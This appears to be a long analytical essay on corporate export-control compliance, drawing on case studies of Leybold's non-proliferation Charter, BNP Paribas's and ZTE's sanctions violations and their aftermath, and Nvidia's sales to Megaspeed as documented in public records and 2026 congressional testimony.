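In Albright's paraphrase, the Charter puts the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons and their delivery systems above commercial interests. Leybold would not supply goods, technology or services, even when the law allowed it, if it knew or had "reason to believe" that the customer would use them to develop or make such weapons. The rule covered states without nuclear weapons that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted full IAEA inspections, and any others the company considered sensitive.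 It did not cover the recognised nuclear powers.

The Charter's "reason to believe" standard was stricter than Germany's new "catch-all" clause, which, according to exportcontrols.info, required a licence for any product if the exporter had *knowledge* of a weapons use. A salesman who avoided asking questions might have complied with the clause, but he would have broken the Charter if he could see warning signs.

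Leybold put the Charter into practice through forms that staff had to complete, one at each major step of an order: the request for a quotation, the negotiations, manufacture, any change to the contract, and shipment. The early forms established who the customer and end user were. One contained 26 questions, including whether an intermediary was involved, whether the customer offered unusually good terms, whether the equipment would stand near a military site, and whether Leybold's engineers would be kept out of other parts of the plant. The question about intermediaries alone would have drawn attention to Alcolac's order from Colimex.

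Many forms needed several signatures, including Herkert's, before the order could move to the next step. Herkert could therefore stop a sale before anyone signed a contract, and his office ranked above the managing directors of the business divisions. Sensitive shipments also needed Heidsieck's approval. The shipping department had instructions to let nothing leave without the export office's signature on the sixth form, even to customers in Germany, so dispatch clerks only had to check for a signature and did not have to judge the buyer.

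The controls extended to small orders. Under a memorandum of August 1992, staff had to fill in the forms for spare parts worth more than 5,000 Deutsche Marks, and for spare parts of any value going to any of more than 35 countries that the German government considered sensitive. The company also needed the German export office's approval to supply parts or repairs to a nuclear power station or research centre in any of twelve named countries, including India, Israel, Iran and Pakistan.

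German law made Heidsieck personally responsible for illegal exports, so the executive with the most to gain from a large order could also be prosecuted over it. But Herkert ultimately reported to Heidsieck, and Albright does not describe anyone who could have overruled the chairman if he wanted a sale to go through.

If doubts remained, Leybold consulted German and American officials, and it dropped the order if either government kept raising questions. In effect, the company gave American officials a veto over exports that were legal in Germany. It is less clear how much Leybold told the authorities. Albright describes regular contact and consultation on doubtful cases, but does not say that the company routinely reported every enquiry it refused.

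A determined buyer tries more than once. After India failed to obtain one item, Leybold received the same request from a trading company in Bangkok and then from a firm in Moscow. It refused both because it kept a database of past requests. A competitor that had seen only the Moscow order would have had no reason to connect it with India. Leybold had trouble getting information about front companies, because neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of them and much of what the two governments knew was classified. According to The Wall Street Journal Europe's *The U.S. Could Learn from Germany's New Export Controls* (1995), Germany was preparing to publish a list of suspect buyers, which no other country had done.

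### What refusing cost

By 1993, Herkert's office had handled about 3,500 cases and turned down many orders, though he gave no number. Leybold had legally exported about 100 pumps to Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center over 20 years, but in 1992 it told the center that it would no longer supply spare parts. Soreq protested that nobody else made compatible heating elements and that some pumps might stop for good. Herkert replied that for six months Leybold had been turning down similar requests from countries that had not accepted full IAEA inspections.

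Leybold had also sold India's Department of Atomic Energy a vacuum furnace for civilian use at its fuel plant in Hyderabad, and now refused to start it up. An executive at a Leybold subsidiary said American authorities had "strongly advised" against the work, although they had no jurisdiction over it. An Indian official accused the company of breaking its word and threatened its future business in the country. Leybold eventually paid the Hyderabad plant a substantial penalty. The Charter bound Leybold's employees but did not release the company from a contract it had already signed. This is a good reason to ask the 26 questions before quoting a price.

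Albright and Gray put the lost business at tens of millions of Deutsche Marks after little more than a year. *Broadening Industry Governance to Include Nonproliferation* (Hund and Seward, 2008) cites a later estimate by Ralf Wirtz, the company's head of trade control. He estimated that refusing sensitive enquiries had cost about €25 million (roughly DM 49 million) in component sales between 1993 and 2003, or €2.5 million a year. The figures are hard to compare because Wirtz counted only components, while the earlier total may include furnaces and other large systems. Neither figure is given as a share of Leybold's total sales, so they do not show how much the policy hurt the company. Leybold's managers expected to earn the money back elsewhere.

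The policy has outlasted several changes of owner. Hund and Seward found it in force when the company belonged to the Swiss group Oerlikon. According to exportcontrols.info, the firms into which Leybold split "tried to maintain" the system, which suggests uneven success. The Swedish group Atlas Copco bought the vacuum-pump business in 2016. A letter to customers in Leybold's *Declaration of the Enduser* (2017) still refers to a "Charta in force" that applies whether or not an export needs official approval. The letter covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, but gives no figure for refused orders.

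### Why Leybold changed

In the same letter, Leybold told customers that its actions were "solely motivated by our conviction" of contributing to non-proliferation. The timing suggests it had other motives too. American defence and intelligence officials had publicly criticised the company in the 1980s, and its managers said it had lost significant business in Japan and the United States because of bad publicity.

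German law was also changing. In early 1989 the government announced fines of up to about $600,000 and prison terms of up to five years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *German Curbs Unlikely to Halt Toxic Weapons*. *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (Rietz, 2002) dates the main tightening to 1990 and 1992. Rietz was a lawyer who defended German executives over illegal exports, especially to Iraq.

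The threat of prosecution over the welders probably came too late to explain the change in management. Heidsieck's team took over the October before the Gulf War, and the federal prosecutor in Connecticut, where the American subsidiary was based, opened his criminal investigation only after the war. The investigation may still have influenced the export office and the Charter, which came later.

German law explains much of the paperwork and Heidsieck's personal liability, but not why Leybold refused orders that the government had licensed. An exporter who has described a sale honestly and received a licence has little to fear from prosecutors. Only concern for the company's reputation or real conviction explains those refusals, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Mark Filtz, the export control manager at the American branch, told Hund and Seward that nobody had ever compared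 the dollar figures. He said the company thought about "what we can lose" but also wanted the policy to be part of its culture.

Fear for its reputation is the better-supported explanation for Leybold's change in 1990, because the company had already lost customers. That fear explains less well why staff were still turning down orders ten years later, when fewer outsiders were watching. The refusals may have become habit by then, as Koh's theory of internalization would predict.

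### Asking other firms to go beyond the law

Hund and Seward worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that spent more than a decade urging companies to do more than export law requires. In 2013 its researchers contacted 57 firms about the idea and interviewed 13. They began with makers of carbon fibre, filament-winding machines and maraging steel, all useful for building centrifuges. *Summary of FY13 Industry Interviews* (Hund, Kurzrok and colleagues, 2013) reports that reactions ranged from strong support to hostility. The firms that agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in the idea than most. The researchers also spoke mainly to export-control staff, and they acknowledged that executives might have different views.

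Nearly all the interviewees wanted tax breaks for compliance software and training. One wanted a certificate to show large customers, who regularly asked for proof of compliance, and another hoped every agency would take a good record into account when setting penalties. Many liked the idea of an independent body that would pool information about suspicious buyers. Such a body might have shown other vacuum suppliers that the requests Leybold received from Bangkok and Moscow were connected.

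Other proposals interested the interviewees less. The researchers suggested a public non-proliferation pledge, like the environmental pledges companies sign, but one interviewee pointed out that consumers care about diamonds but not dual-use goods. Several doubted that investors would care. Another feared that anything voluntary would become compulsory, as quality standards had in the steel industry. Some were unwilling to help competitors avoid trouble. One interviewee deleted most illegitimate requests instead of reporting them because the official follow-up was so burdensome.

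Enforcement had mixed effects. One firm tightened its checks after an FBI raid, while another, which had nearly gone out of business during an investigation that found nothing, did not want to adopt any of the laboratory's ideas. A firm that spent $250,000 a year on export control complained that TW Metals, a metals distributor, had paid only $500,000, or two years of that spending, for 45 illegal shipments through Canada to China and Israel. The interviewee thought some companies would risk a penalty, but said that his own would keep its programme anyway.

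Going beyond the law remains unusual. *Engaging Industry in Supporting Self Regulation* (Hund and Weise, 2016) reports a review of 254 Japanese companies, 31 of which (12 percent) had clear public statements of commitment to non-proliferation through strict export control. The reviewers had selected companies already likely to have compliance programmes, so the share among all exporters is probably lower.

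A sceptic could argue that policies like Leybold's will spread only where refusing a sale costs little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar argument about treaties. Some of the interviews support this view. When American restrictions on Libya eased in the late 2000s, one firm stayed out of the market, partly because the extra compliance work would have outweighed the business. Hund and colleagues also found that firms' openness to voluntary measures depended in part on how much competition they thought they faced.

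Leybold lost tens of millions of marks by refusing sales, and it paid a penalty to India. But selling to everyone had also become expensive, because it had driven away customers in Japan and the United States. If avoiding damage to a firm's reputation counts as a business reason, almost any refusal can look like good business afterwards, and the sceptic's claim becomes impossible to disprove. The claim can be tested only on a firm with good customers to lose and no scandal behind it.

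A refusal also achieves less when the buyer can go to a competitor. One of the American firms lost a $200,000 order when the government denied it a licence, and it expected a foreign supplier to fill the order without any later check by American officials. Soreq could buy its heating elements only from Leybold, so a refusal by Leybold could stop the pumps.

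## BNP Paribas and ZTE: compliance staff overruled, and oversight imposed from outside

Unlike Bernhard Herkert at Leybold, who could stop an order by withholding his signature, compliance officers at BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, mostly wrote memos. From 2003 they warned colleagues that the bank was getting around American sanctions. Payments that evaded the sanctions continued until 2007 for Sudanese customers, 2010 for Cuban ones and 2012 for an Iranian-controlled company.

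Their memos are public because BNP agreed in June 2014 to plead guilty in the United States and accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true. Prosecutors chose which emails to quote and identified people by job title instead of name. The document is therefore good evidence of what staff wrote, but weaker evidence of why a particular executive ignored them.

### Leaving out the customer's name

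American sanctions reach a French bank mainly through the dollar. When a Sudanese bank pays a foreign supplier in dollars, the money normally passes between accounts at banks in the United States, a step called clearing. Those banks use software to search each payment message for the names of sanctioned countries, companies and people, and they block any payment that matches.

BNP's staff got payments past the software by removing the words it searched for. Until 2004 the bank's written procedure was never to name Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. Customers also asked the bank to leave out such names, sometimes citing the embargo as the reason.

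BNP's Geneva subsidiary, which handled most of the Sudanese business, also used "satellite banks", independent banks that were neither Sudanese nor American and held accounts in Geneva. A Sudanese bank that owed a supplier dollars would first move the money to a satellite bank's Geneva account, without involving an American bank. A day or two later the satellite bank would pay the supplier through the United States, and the American bank would see only the satellite bank's name. Geneva staff encouraged the delay so that nobody could match the two transfers.

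BNP staff in Paris ran eight loan facilities in dollars for Cuban business and hid the Cuban parties behind transfers through another French bank. In February 2006, back-office employees forgot to leave out the names of Cuban entities in three payments. BNP's New York branch blocked two of them, and an unaffiliated American bank blocked the third. BNP staff deleted the Cuban references, combined the three payments into one and sent it through the unaffiliated bank, which did not know that it had already blocked part of the money.

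### Memos from compliance

A senior compliance officer from Paris noticed the altered messages while visiting Geneva in 2003 and told executives in the corporate and investment bank. In August 2005 a senior compliance officer in Geneva wrote that nine Arab banks held accounts there only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, and that this amounted to circumventing the embargo. When a colleague raised the same concern, a high-level Geneva employee replied that the business had the full support of general management in Paris.

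The Geneva compliance officers then arranged a meeting with senior executives from Geneva and Paris in September 2005. A senior Paris executive dismissed their concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

Compliance staff had one chance to withhold consent, in July 2006, when a credit committee of the bank's general management reviewed the Sudanese business. Senior compliance staff signed off on it. An email summarising the meeting cited a long relationship and significant commercial stakes, and added that "Compliance does not want to stand in the way". The compliance staff attached a recommendation to respect the American embargo strictly, which would have prevented the business from continuing in its existing form, but the bank did not follow it.

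Some compliance officers went further and helped to plan the evasion. In May 2006 the head of ethics and compliance in New York objected to "cover payments", transfers between banks that leave out the customers' names. In response, a compliance officer in Paris told his colleagues they could stop dealing in dollars with the sanctioned countries, deceive one of the American banks, or clear the payments somewhere other than BNP New York, the option he favoured. After the three blocked Cuban payments, compliance staff had already recommended clearing through the unconnected bank "as a lesser evil". Paris sent that bank 188 payments for the same loan facility, worth about $37 million, without telling it that they involved Cuba.

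Compliance staff were most persistent about the currency of the Cuban loans. From late 2006 they pressed the commodities-lending desk to convert the loans from dollars to euros, and the desk converted several. In May 2007 a compliance officer described two options for a remaining loan facility of several hundred million dollars. BNP could leave it out of what it told the Americans, or renegotiate the currency with the borrowers and the other banks. He suggested leaving it out. In June the head of compliance chose to renegotiate, and a handwritten note on a memo recorded his decision.

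The head of compliance at one of the five largest banks in the world could not make the lending desk carry out his decision. In September 2008 a compliance officer wrote that the matter was "more or less at a dead-end" after two years of pressure. In December 2009 an employee on the desk still described one of the Cuban borrowers as a strategic customer, and dollar payments continued until early 2010.

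Compliance staff also told the desk in 2009 that dollar payments on six letters of credit for Iranian oil were no longer allowed, and the bank made the payments anyway.

### The lawyers' opinions

In September 2004, BNP promised the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and New York State's banking department that it would improve controls at its New York branch. Shortly afterwards, executives from Paris and Geneva met and moved the sanctioned countries' payments to the unconnected American bank, partly to reduce the New York branch's exposure to regulators.

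An American law firm gave this plan some support in October 2004. It advised that sanctions applied to all dollar payments cleared in the United States, even those begun abroad, but suggested that BNP itself might avoid penalties if none of its American offices or staff took part. Employees later said they had relied on this advice. It could not have justified the Cuban business, because more than 96 percent of those payments went through BNP New York.

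On 6 March 2006 the same law firm gave BNP less favourable advice. It wrote that the blocked Cuban payments broke the sanctions whichever bank cleared them, and that BNP should consider leaving the loan facility. A junior lawyer in Paris forwarded the memo to a compliance officer. A senior lawyer reprimanded the junior for sending it "to just anyone", and the junior replied that the compliance officer would delete the email. The senior lawyer then told the firm to stop work on the file. In May a second firm warned that leaving out names to avoid sanctions could be a crime. In July BNP adopted a policy telling its offices abroad to take American sanctions into account.

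These warnings helped determine the size of the penalty. For each country, prosecutors counted payments from the point when they believed the bank could no longer claim ignorance.

| Business | Payments counted | What had made the law clear by then | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | July 2006 to June 2007 | The lawyers' opinions of 2006 and the bank's own policy | $6.4 billion |
| Cuba | October 2004 to early 2010 | The lawyers' opinion of October 2004 | $1.747 billion |
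| Iranian-controlled company in Dubai | December 2011 to November 2012 | A British bank's refusal of a payment | $586.1 million |
| Iranian oil company | 2009 | The end of an American exemption in November 2008 | $100.5 million |

The four amounts add up to the $8.8336 billion that BNP agreed to forfeit. The bank also paid a $140 million fine and accepted five years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. No global bank had previously pleaded guilty to sanctions violations on this scale.

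### What BNP stood to gain

By 2006 BNP's Geneva subsidiary managed letters of credit covering about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. In February 2007 a Paris compliance officer called Sudan a major and recurring source of income for the subsidiary. Prosecutors did not state how much BNP earned from the business.

If the bank kept 1 percent of the $8.8 billion, or about $88 million, the penalty was about a hundred times the profit. Under the deterrence formula in the first section, BNP would then have expected to gain from breaking the law only if it had put the chance of discovery below about 1 in 100.

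But nobody at BNP could have cited a $9 billion penalty in 2006, because no bank had paid one. The closest precedent was the $80 million that the Dutch bank ABN AMRO had paid American authorities in December 2005 over similar payments. A profit of $88 million would have covered a fine of that size even if the bank had been certain to be caught. Compliance officers did use the ABN AMRO case. One of them wrote in January 2006 that a risk the bank had thought non-existent was "becoming a little less so". That was an accurate reading of the case, but it was unlikely to persuade a profitable lending desk.

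The bank stopped the Sudanese business soon after officials from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces American sanctions, asked about it in May 2007. They had not asked about Cuba, and the last Cuban loan facility stayed in dollars for almost three more years. Payments for the Dubai company continued until November 2012, long after BNP had promised to cooperate with prosecutors.

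BNP also delayed handing over evidence. A whistleblower in London had reported in 2006 that an American executive was arranging business with the Iranian government. That business stopped within the year, but BNP did not tell the authorities about it until December 2011, eight months after the deadline for prosecuting the executive had passed.

### Evasion as office work at ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, agreed in 2010 to supply network equipment to two Iranian companies. Both contracts required American parts, which ZTE could not legally send to Iran without an American licence. When ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017, it admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*. According to that document, ZTE's managers planned to route the parts through an "isolation company", Beijing 8 Star, a small trading firm that two ZTE employees had set up as a side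 business. Beijing 8 Star would buy and ship the American parts so that ZTE's name would not appear on them.

Beijing 8 Star had no shipping history, and ZTE's managers thought customs officers were less likely to search containers from a well-known manufacturer. ZTE therefore shipped the American parts itself, packed among its own products. It did not identify the parts on the customs declarations but did list them on the packing slips inside the containers.

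In early 2011 senior management ordered a company-level "export control project team" to deal with the problem. By September the chief executive, the general counsel and two executive vice presidents had signed its proposal to find better isolation companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* identifies ZTE's legal department as the drafter of the 2011 plan. In March 2016 the bureau published two of the company's planning documents, including one titled "Proposal for Import and Export Control Risk Avoidance". Iran Watch's *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities* (2016) reproduces both.

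The work also resembled compliance work. The team identified which American laws applied, ranked the risks by country, named Iran as the largest, and obtained senior management's commitment in writing. The European Commission recommends these steps for an internal compliance programme, but ZTE's lawyers used them to conceal shipments.

In March 2012 Reuters reported that ZTE had sold a surveillance system containing American parts to one of the Iranian companies, and the Commerce Department demanded the contract and packing list from ZTE's American subsidiary in Texas. According to an FBI affidavit that leaked that July, Ashley Yablon, the subsidiary's general counsel, told agents that he had seen the contract and that colleagues had discussed destroying or altering records. He could refuse to take part, but going to the FBI was the only effective step open to him, because he had no authority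 over shipments from China and the parent company's general counsel had signed the evasion plan.

ZTE stopped sending new American equipment to Iran in the summer of 2012. A year later its Tehran office invited executives to come and see the pressure customers were putting on it. The chief executive and his deputies decided to resume the shipments, partly because they feared the penalty clauses in the Iranian contracts. Leybold had faced the same problem over the furnace at Hyderabad and had paid the penalty.

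This time a committee chose the intermediary, scoring candidates on sales volume, size, cost and willingness to cooperate. It picked a large Chinese manufacturer that already had a business, so ZTE's lawyers did not have to invent one. ZTE's contract with the manufacturer did not mention Iran and required the manufacturer to obey all export laws, including American ones. The manufacturer then signed contracts worth about $195 million with the two Iranian companies.

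Meanwhile, ZTE's outside lawyers were assuring American prosecutors that the Iranian business had ended, because ZTE's managers had told them this. In January 2016 the lawyers asked ZTE to give a firm of forensic accountants wider access to its computer systems. ZTE formed a team of 13 employees to remove the newer Iranian sales from its databases, and set the team's emails to delete automatically every night. Each member signed a nondisclosure agreement with a penalty of one million yuan (about $150,000) for breaking it. ZTE admitted the deception through its lawyers in April 2016, a month after the Commerce Department had restricted its access to American goods.

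The quoted record contains no objection from anyone at ZTE's headquarters. That is weak evidence that nobody objected, since prosecutors didn't need to quote dissenters to prove their case, and the promises of silence would have discouraged written protests. But the people responsible for interpreting export law wrote the evasion plan and their superior signed it, so an employee in Shenzhen with doubts would have had to raise them with the department that drafted the plan.

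### Thirty-nine employees

In March 2017 ZTE settled with three American agencies for $1.19 billion. It had to pay $892 million, and the Commerce Department suspended the other $300 million on condition of good behaviour. Even if all $195 million from the later Iranian contracts had been profit, the sales would have made financial sense only if ZTE's managers had put the chance of an $892 million penalty below about 22 percent. The managers had resumed the sales while a criminal investigation was already open but, like BNP's staff, they had no reason to expect a penalty of this size.

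The plea agreement required ZTE to dismiss the four executives who had signed the 2011 plan, according to JD Supra. ZTE also told the American government that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for details of their jobs, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described, and that all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses. It issued the letters about a month after the bureau asked.

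On 15 April 2018 the bureau activated a seven-year ban it had suspended as part of the settlement. The ban barred anyone from supplying ZTE with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. ZTE had asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. The bureau replied that ZTE had often taken risks that looked irrational, and that its motive did not matter. It reasoned that if $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to.

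ZTE's question deserves a better answer than the bureau gave. The formula for deterrence treats a company as a single person weighing gains and losses, but the managers who would have had to cut the bonuses would have been punishing colleagues for carrying out an approved plan. That would have been awkward and might have encouraged those colleagues to talk, while the penalty for a false letter would fall on the whole company, and only if an outsider checked. BNP's lending desk had similar incentives, since it kept its customers while the shareholders eventually paid the penalty.

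The ban stopped most of ZTE's business within weeks, because its products depended on American chips. In May President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business. Under a new settlement of 8 June, ZTE paid $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, on top of the $361 million it had already paid the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July. ZTE had to replace its board and senior leadership and would be on probation for ten years.

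### Overseers inside the company

A monitor is an outsider placed in a company, usually under a settlement with prosecutors or regulators, to check and report on its compliance. ZTE eventually had two. Judge Ed Kinkeade, who accepted ZTE's guilty plea in Dallas, appointed James Stanton, a local lawyer and former judge. Under the June 2018 settlement, the Commerce Department chose Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, as special compliance coordinator for ten years.

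The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd* sets out the terms of the 2017 settlement, which address weaknesses in an ordinary compliance officer's position. The court's monitor would also serve as the Commerce Department's auditor for three years, following the same checklist that an American exporter could use. If he found an unreported violation, he could tell ZTE's general counsel or go straight to the bureau. If he told the general counsel and ZTE did not report it within 14 business days, he had to report it himself.

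He also had to tell the bureau if anyone at ZTE refused him information. The company could not retaliate against him, claim legal privilege over his documents, or employ him for two years after he finished. Outside assessors at AI developers would need similar protections. But ZTE still paid him, and in its own dealings with the bureau it could withhold documents that it claimed were Chinese state secrets.

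These powers did not expose ZTE's false letters about discipline. ZTE sent the second letter in July 2017, four months after the plea, and the bureau says it found the falsehoods through its own request for pay records. An auditor checking shipments and licences has no particular reason to look at the payroll.

Neither overseer's reports are public, so outsiders cannot tell what violations they found, if any. The available accounts come mainly from ZTE. In a letter to business partners, it wrote that both teams had visited many of its sites, attended training sessions and made recommendations that it was carrying out. After the false letters came to light, Judge Kinkeade extended Stanton's term by two years, to March 2022. When that term ended, he held ZTE responsible for a former research director's part in a visa-fraud scheme during the probation, but he imposed no further punishment. The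 ruling is poor evidence for a complete change of conduct, but it did not concern exports to Iran and does not show that the old trade had resumed.

### Did the penalties strengthen compliance staff?

When BNP settled in 2014, it announced that a new department in New York would oversee the whole group's compliance with American sanctions, and that all the group's dollar payments would pass through the New York branch. Thirteen employees left the bank under its settlement with New York's financial regulator, and the regulator barred some of the bank's business lines from clearing dollars for a year.

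Restrepo Amariles and Winkler (2018), in *U.S. Economic Sanctions and the Corporate Compliance of Foreign Banks*, argue that such reforms changed the structure and philosophy of European banks' compliance offices so much that compliance was becoming "Americanized". BNP's new arrangement supports their claim about structure. Compliance staff in Paris and Geneva had known about the Sudanese payments for years, while the New York branch received payment messages that omitted the names of sanctioned parties. Moving control to New York gave it to people American regulators could question directly.

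Budgets and staff numbers are a poorer test of a compliance office. BNP already had compliance officers in Geneva, Paris and New York, and a compliance team attached to the investment bank. They recognised the problem early and described it accurately, but they could not halt payments against the wishes of the business, and hiring more of them would not have given them that power.

The first penalty achieved little at ZTE. The company had pleaded guilty over a scheme drafted in its legal department, yet in March 2018, a year after the settlement, its chief legal officer was also its acting chief compliance officer. ZTE's later documents describe clearer authority for compliance, including a committee that can veto any business involving controlled goods. Lawrence Koh, its chief export control compliance officer, has also written to partners about software that assesses export risks.

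These are the company's descriptions of itself, addressed to suppliers who needed reassurance, and they mention no refused order. They do support the limited claim that the ban strengthened the position of compliance staff. ZTE could pay the $892 million and carry on, but the ban threatened its survival, so staff who could prevent another one had an argument that no sales director could easily dismiss. It is unknown whether they have used it against a large customer.

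### Whose rules?

The rules in both cases were mainly American laws applied abroad. The United States had banned most trade with Cuba, Iran and Sudan on its own authority, and neither France nor China had agreed to those embargoes.

This caused difficulty for compliance officers outside the United States. Restrepo Amariles and Winkler write that these officers usually work in a domestic setting, doubt the reach of American law, and see nothing wrong in breaching sanctions that have no equivalent at home. BNP's staff said similar things to investigators. But the memos show that several officers understood the law quite well and objected, so doubt about its reach explains only part of what happened and was more useful as an excuse for the people who overruled them.

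In the Cuban case the compliance officers also faced a conflict of laws. Since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American measures, including the Cuban embargo rules. A compliance officer in Paris who insisted on following the embargo was formally recommending something that EU law restricted. Nobody at BNP raised this conflict in the emails that prosecutors quoted.

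International rules applied only marginally to BNP's business in Sudan. In March 2005 the UN Security Council adopted a binding resolution on Darfur that provided for travel bans and asset freezes against listed people and extended an arms embargo, but it did not forbid BNP to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. Even so, in May 2007 a Paris executive responsible for compliance wrote that nobody would understand why the bank stayed in Sudan while the world was pressing for an end to the violence. Parella found this kind of reputational pressure in other companies. BNP stopped the business the next month, after the Treasury had already questioned it.

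Some of ZTE's parts were more closely connected to international agreements. The product codes in its plea cover electronics and encryption equipment that the United States controls in line with the Wassenaar lists, along with many items that the United States controls unilaterally. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how companies treat an obligation that their own government has accepted. Companies could not dismiss such an obligation as another country's rule, and BNP's Geneva officers might have found it easier to argue for. But it would not necessarily be enforced as strongly. American officials could punish BNP and ZTE because a large international bank needs dollars and ZTE needed American chips, while the Security Council's 1540 Committee controls nothing that a company needs.

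Dependence on one country's government also has a drawback. The Commerce Department lifted its seven-year ban on ZTE after 89 days, while Trump was negotiating with Xi over trade. A compliance officer in Shenzhen could reasonably have concluded that the next ban would also be open to negotiation.

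## Nvidia and Megaspeed: export compliance at the leading AI chip company

Nvidia has to follow its own government's export law, whereas ZTE's lawyers were dealing with another country's. Nvidia, based in California, designs the chips that most AI developers use to train their models, and the United States forbids it to sell the most advanced ones to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted one of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, because of the risk that such chips would reach buyers the United States had not approved.

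Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it follows American export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has obeyed the law and has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, so it is too early to say how many chips, if any, were diverted. Much more is known about who did the compliance work at Nvidia and what other work they did.

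### How a chip travels from Nvidia to a cloud company

American export rules require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send AI chips above certain performance thresholds to China. Since 2023 they have also required one for sales of these chips to companies outside China whose parent is Chinese. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are above the thresholds, and the government has kept them out of China. By January 2026, however, officials were drafting conditions for sales of an older chip, the H200.

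TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of these chips, so they may never enter the United States. American law still covers them through the "foreign direct product rule", which extends licensing requirements to goods made abroad with American technology. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains.

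Until 19 November 2026, a cloud company in Singapore could generally buy Blackwell chips without a licence if it was not Chinese-owned and did not pass them on to a forbidden user. The United States then began to require licences for high-end AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries. Before the change, officials did not have to approve each sale to Megaspeed, so Nvidia and its partners had to decide for themselves whether the buyer was what it claimed to be. Ownership was one thing to check, because Megaspeed began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. American investigators have been looking into both its ownership and where its chips went, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

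Nvidia's chips usually reach a data centre through other companies. Server makers (original equipment manufacturers) build the chips into computers and sell them to cloud companies, which install the computers in data centres, often in a different country from their head office, and rent out time on them. Huang told House members that this chain has "too many points of leakages", according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

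Renting complicates the rules because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without receiving any hardware. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated access to computing power as an export. In guidance issued in May 2025, it warned that a provider that knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence might still need a licence. NextShark, citing The Next Web, reports that Megaspeed rented much of its Nvidia equipment to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If the computers stayed in Southeast Asia, the rentals may have been legal. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

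At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, listed "remote access workarounds" alongside smuggling as ways around the controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, machine-made transcript). But an export officer at Nvidia in 2025 would have had to treat the two differently. She had a duty to prevent smuggling, which was a crime, while the rules in most cases let her customers rent remote access to Chinese companies.

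### The dates, and who vouches for them

Huang gave sworn testimony twice. On 1 December 2026, leaders of two House committees questioned him for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors, and two days later he appeared at the Senate hearing. The House committees released the transcript of the first session on 4 December, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) includes an index. The testimony is good evidence of what Huang claims to have known but weaker evidence of what happened, since by the committee's count he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

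Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a sworn interview to the same committees on 2 December. That evening the Republican majority published a summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). A summary by critics is less reliable than a transcript, and members' remarks to reporters are less reliable still. For example, KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, told reporters Teter had described a former Megaspeed executive asking Huang for a job at Nvidia, but according to the majority's summary, she asked a group of Nvidia employees.

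The government has published one account, a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 17 November 2026. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises it. The table lists the statement's dates beside those from other sources.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
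| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list | Joint statement, Nvidia, Huang's Senate testimony |
| Late summer 2025 | Teter contacts Commerce officials about Megaspeed | Press reports; the House summary gives only the year |
| October 2025 | Teter directs Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed | House summary |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors | Bloomberg, from Malaysian trade records |
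| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed and six other companies | Commerce Department |
| 1–3 December 2026 | Huang and Teter answer questions in Congress | The committees |

The sources disagree about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. June 2025 has more support, but the joint statement may not be independent confirmation, because the government may have taken that date from Nvidia. June and October could both be right if Nvidia listed Megaspeed in June and Teter extended or enforced the block in October. According to the House summary, Nvidia also blocked Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, but the summary gives no date.

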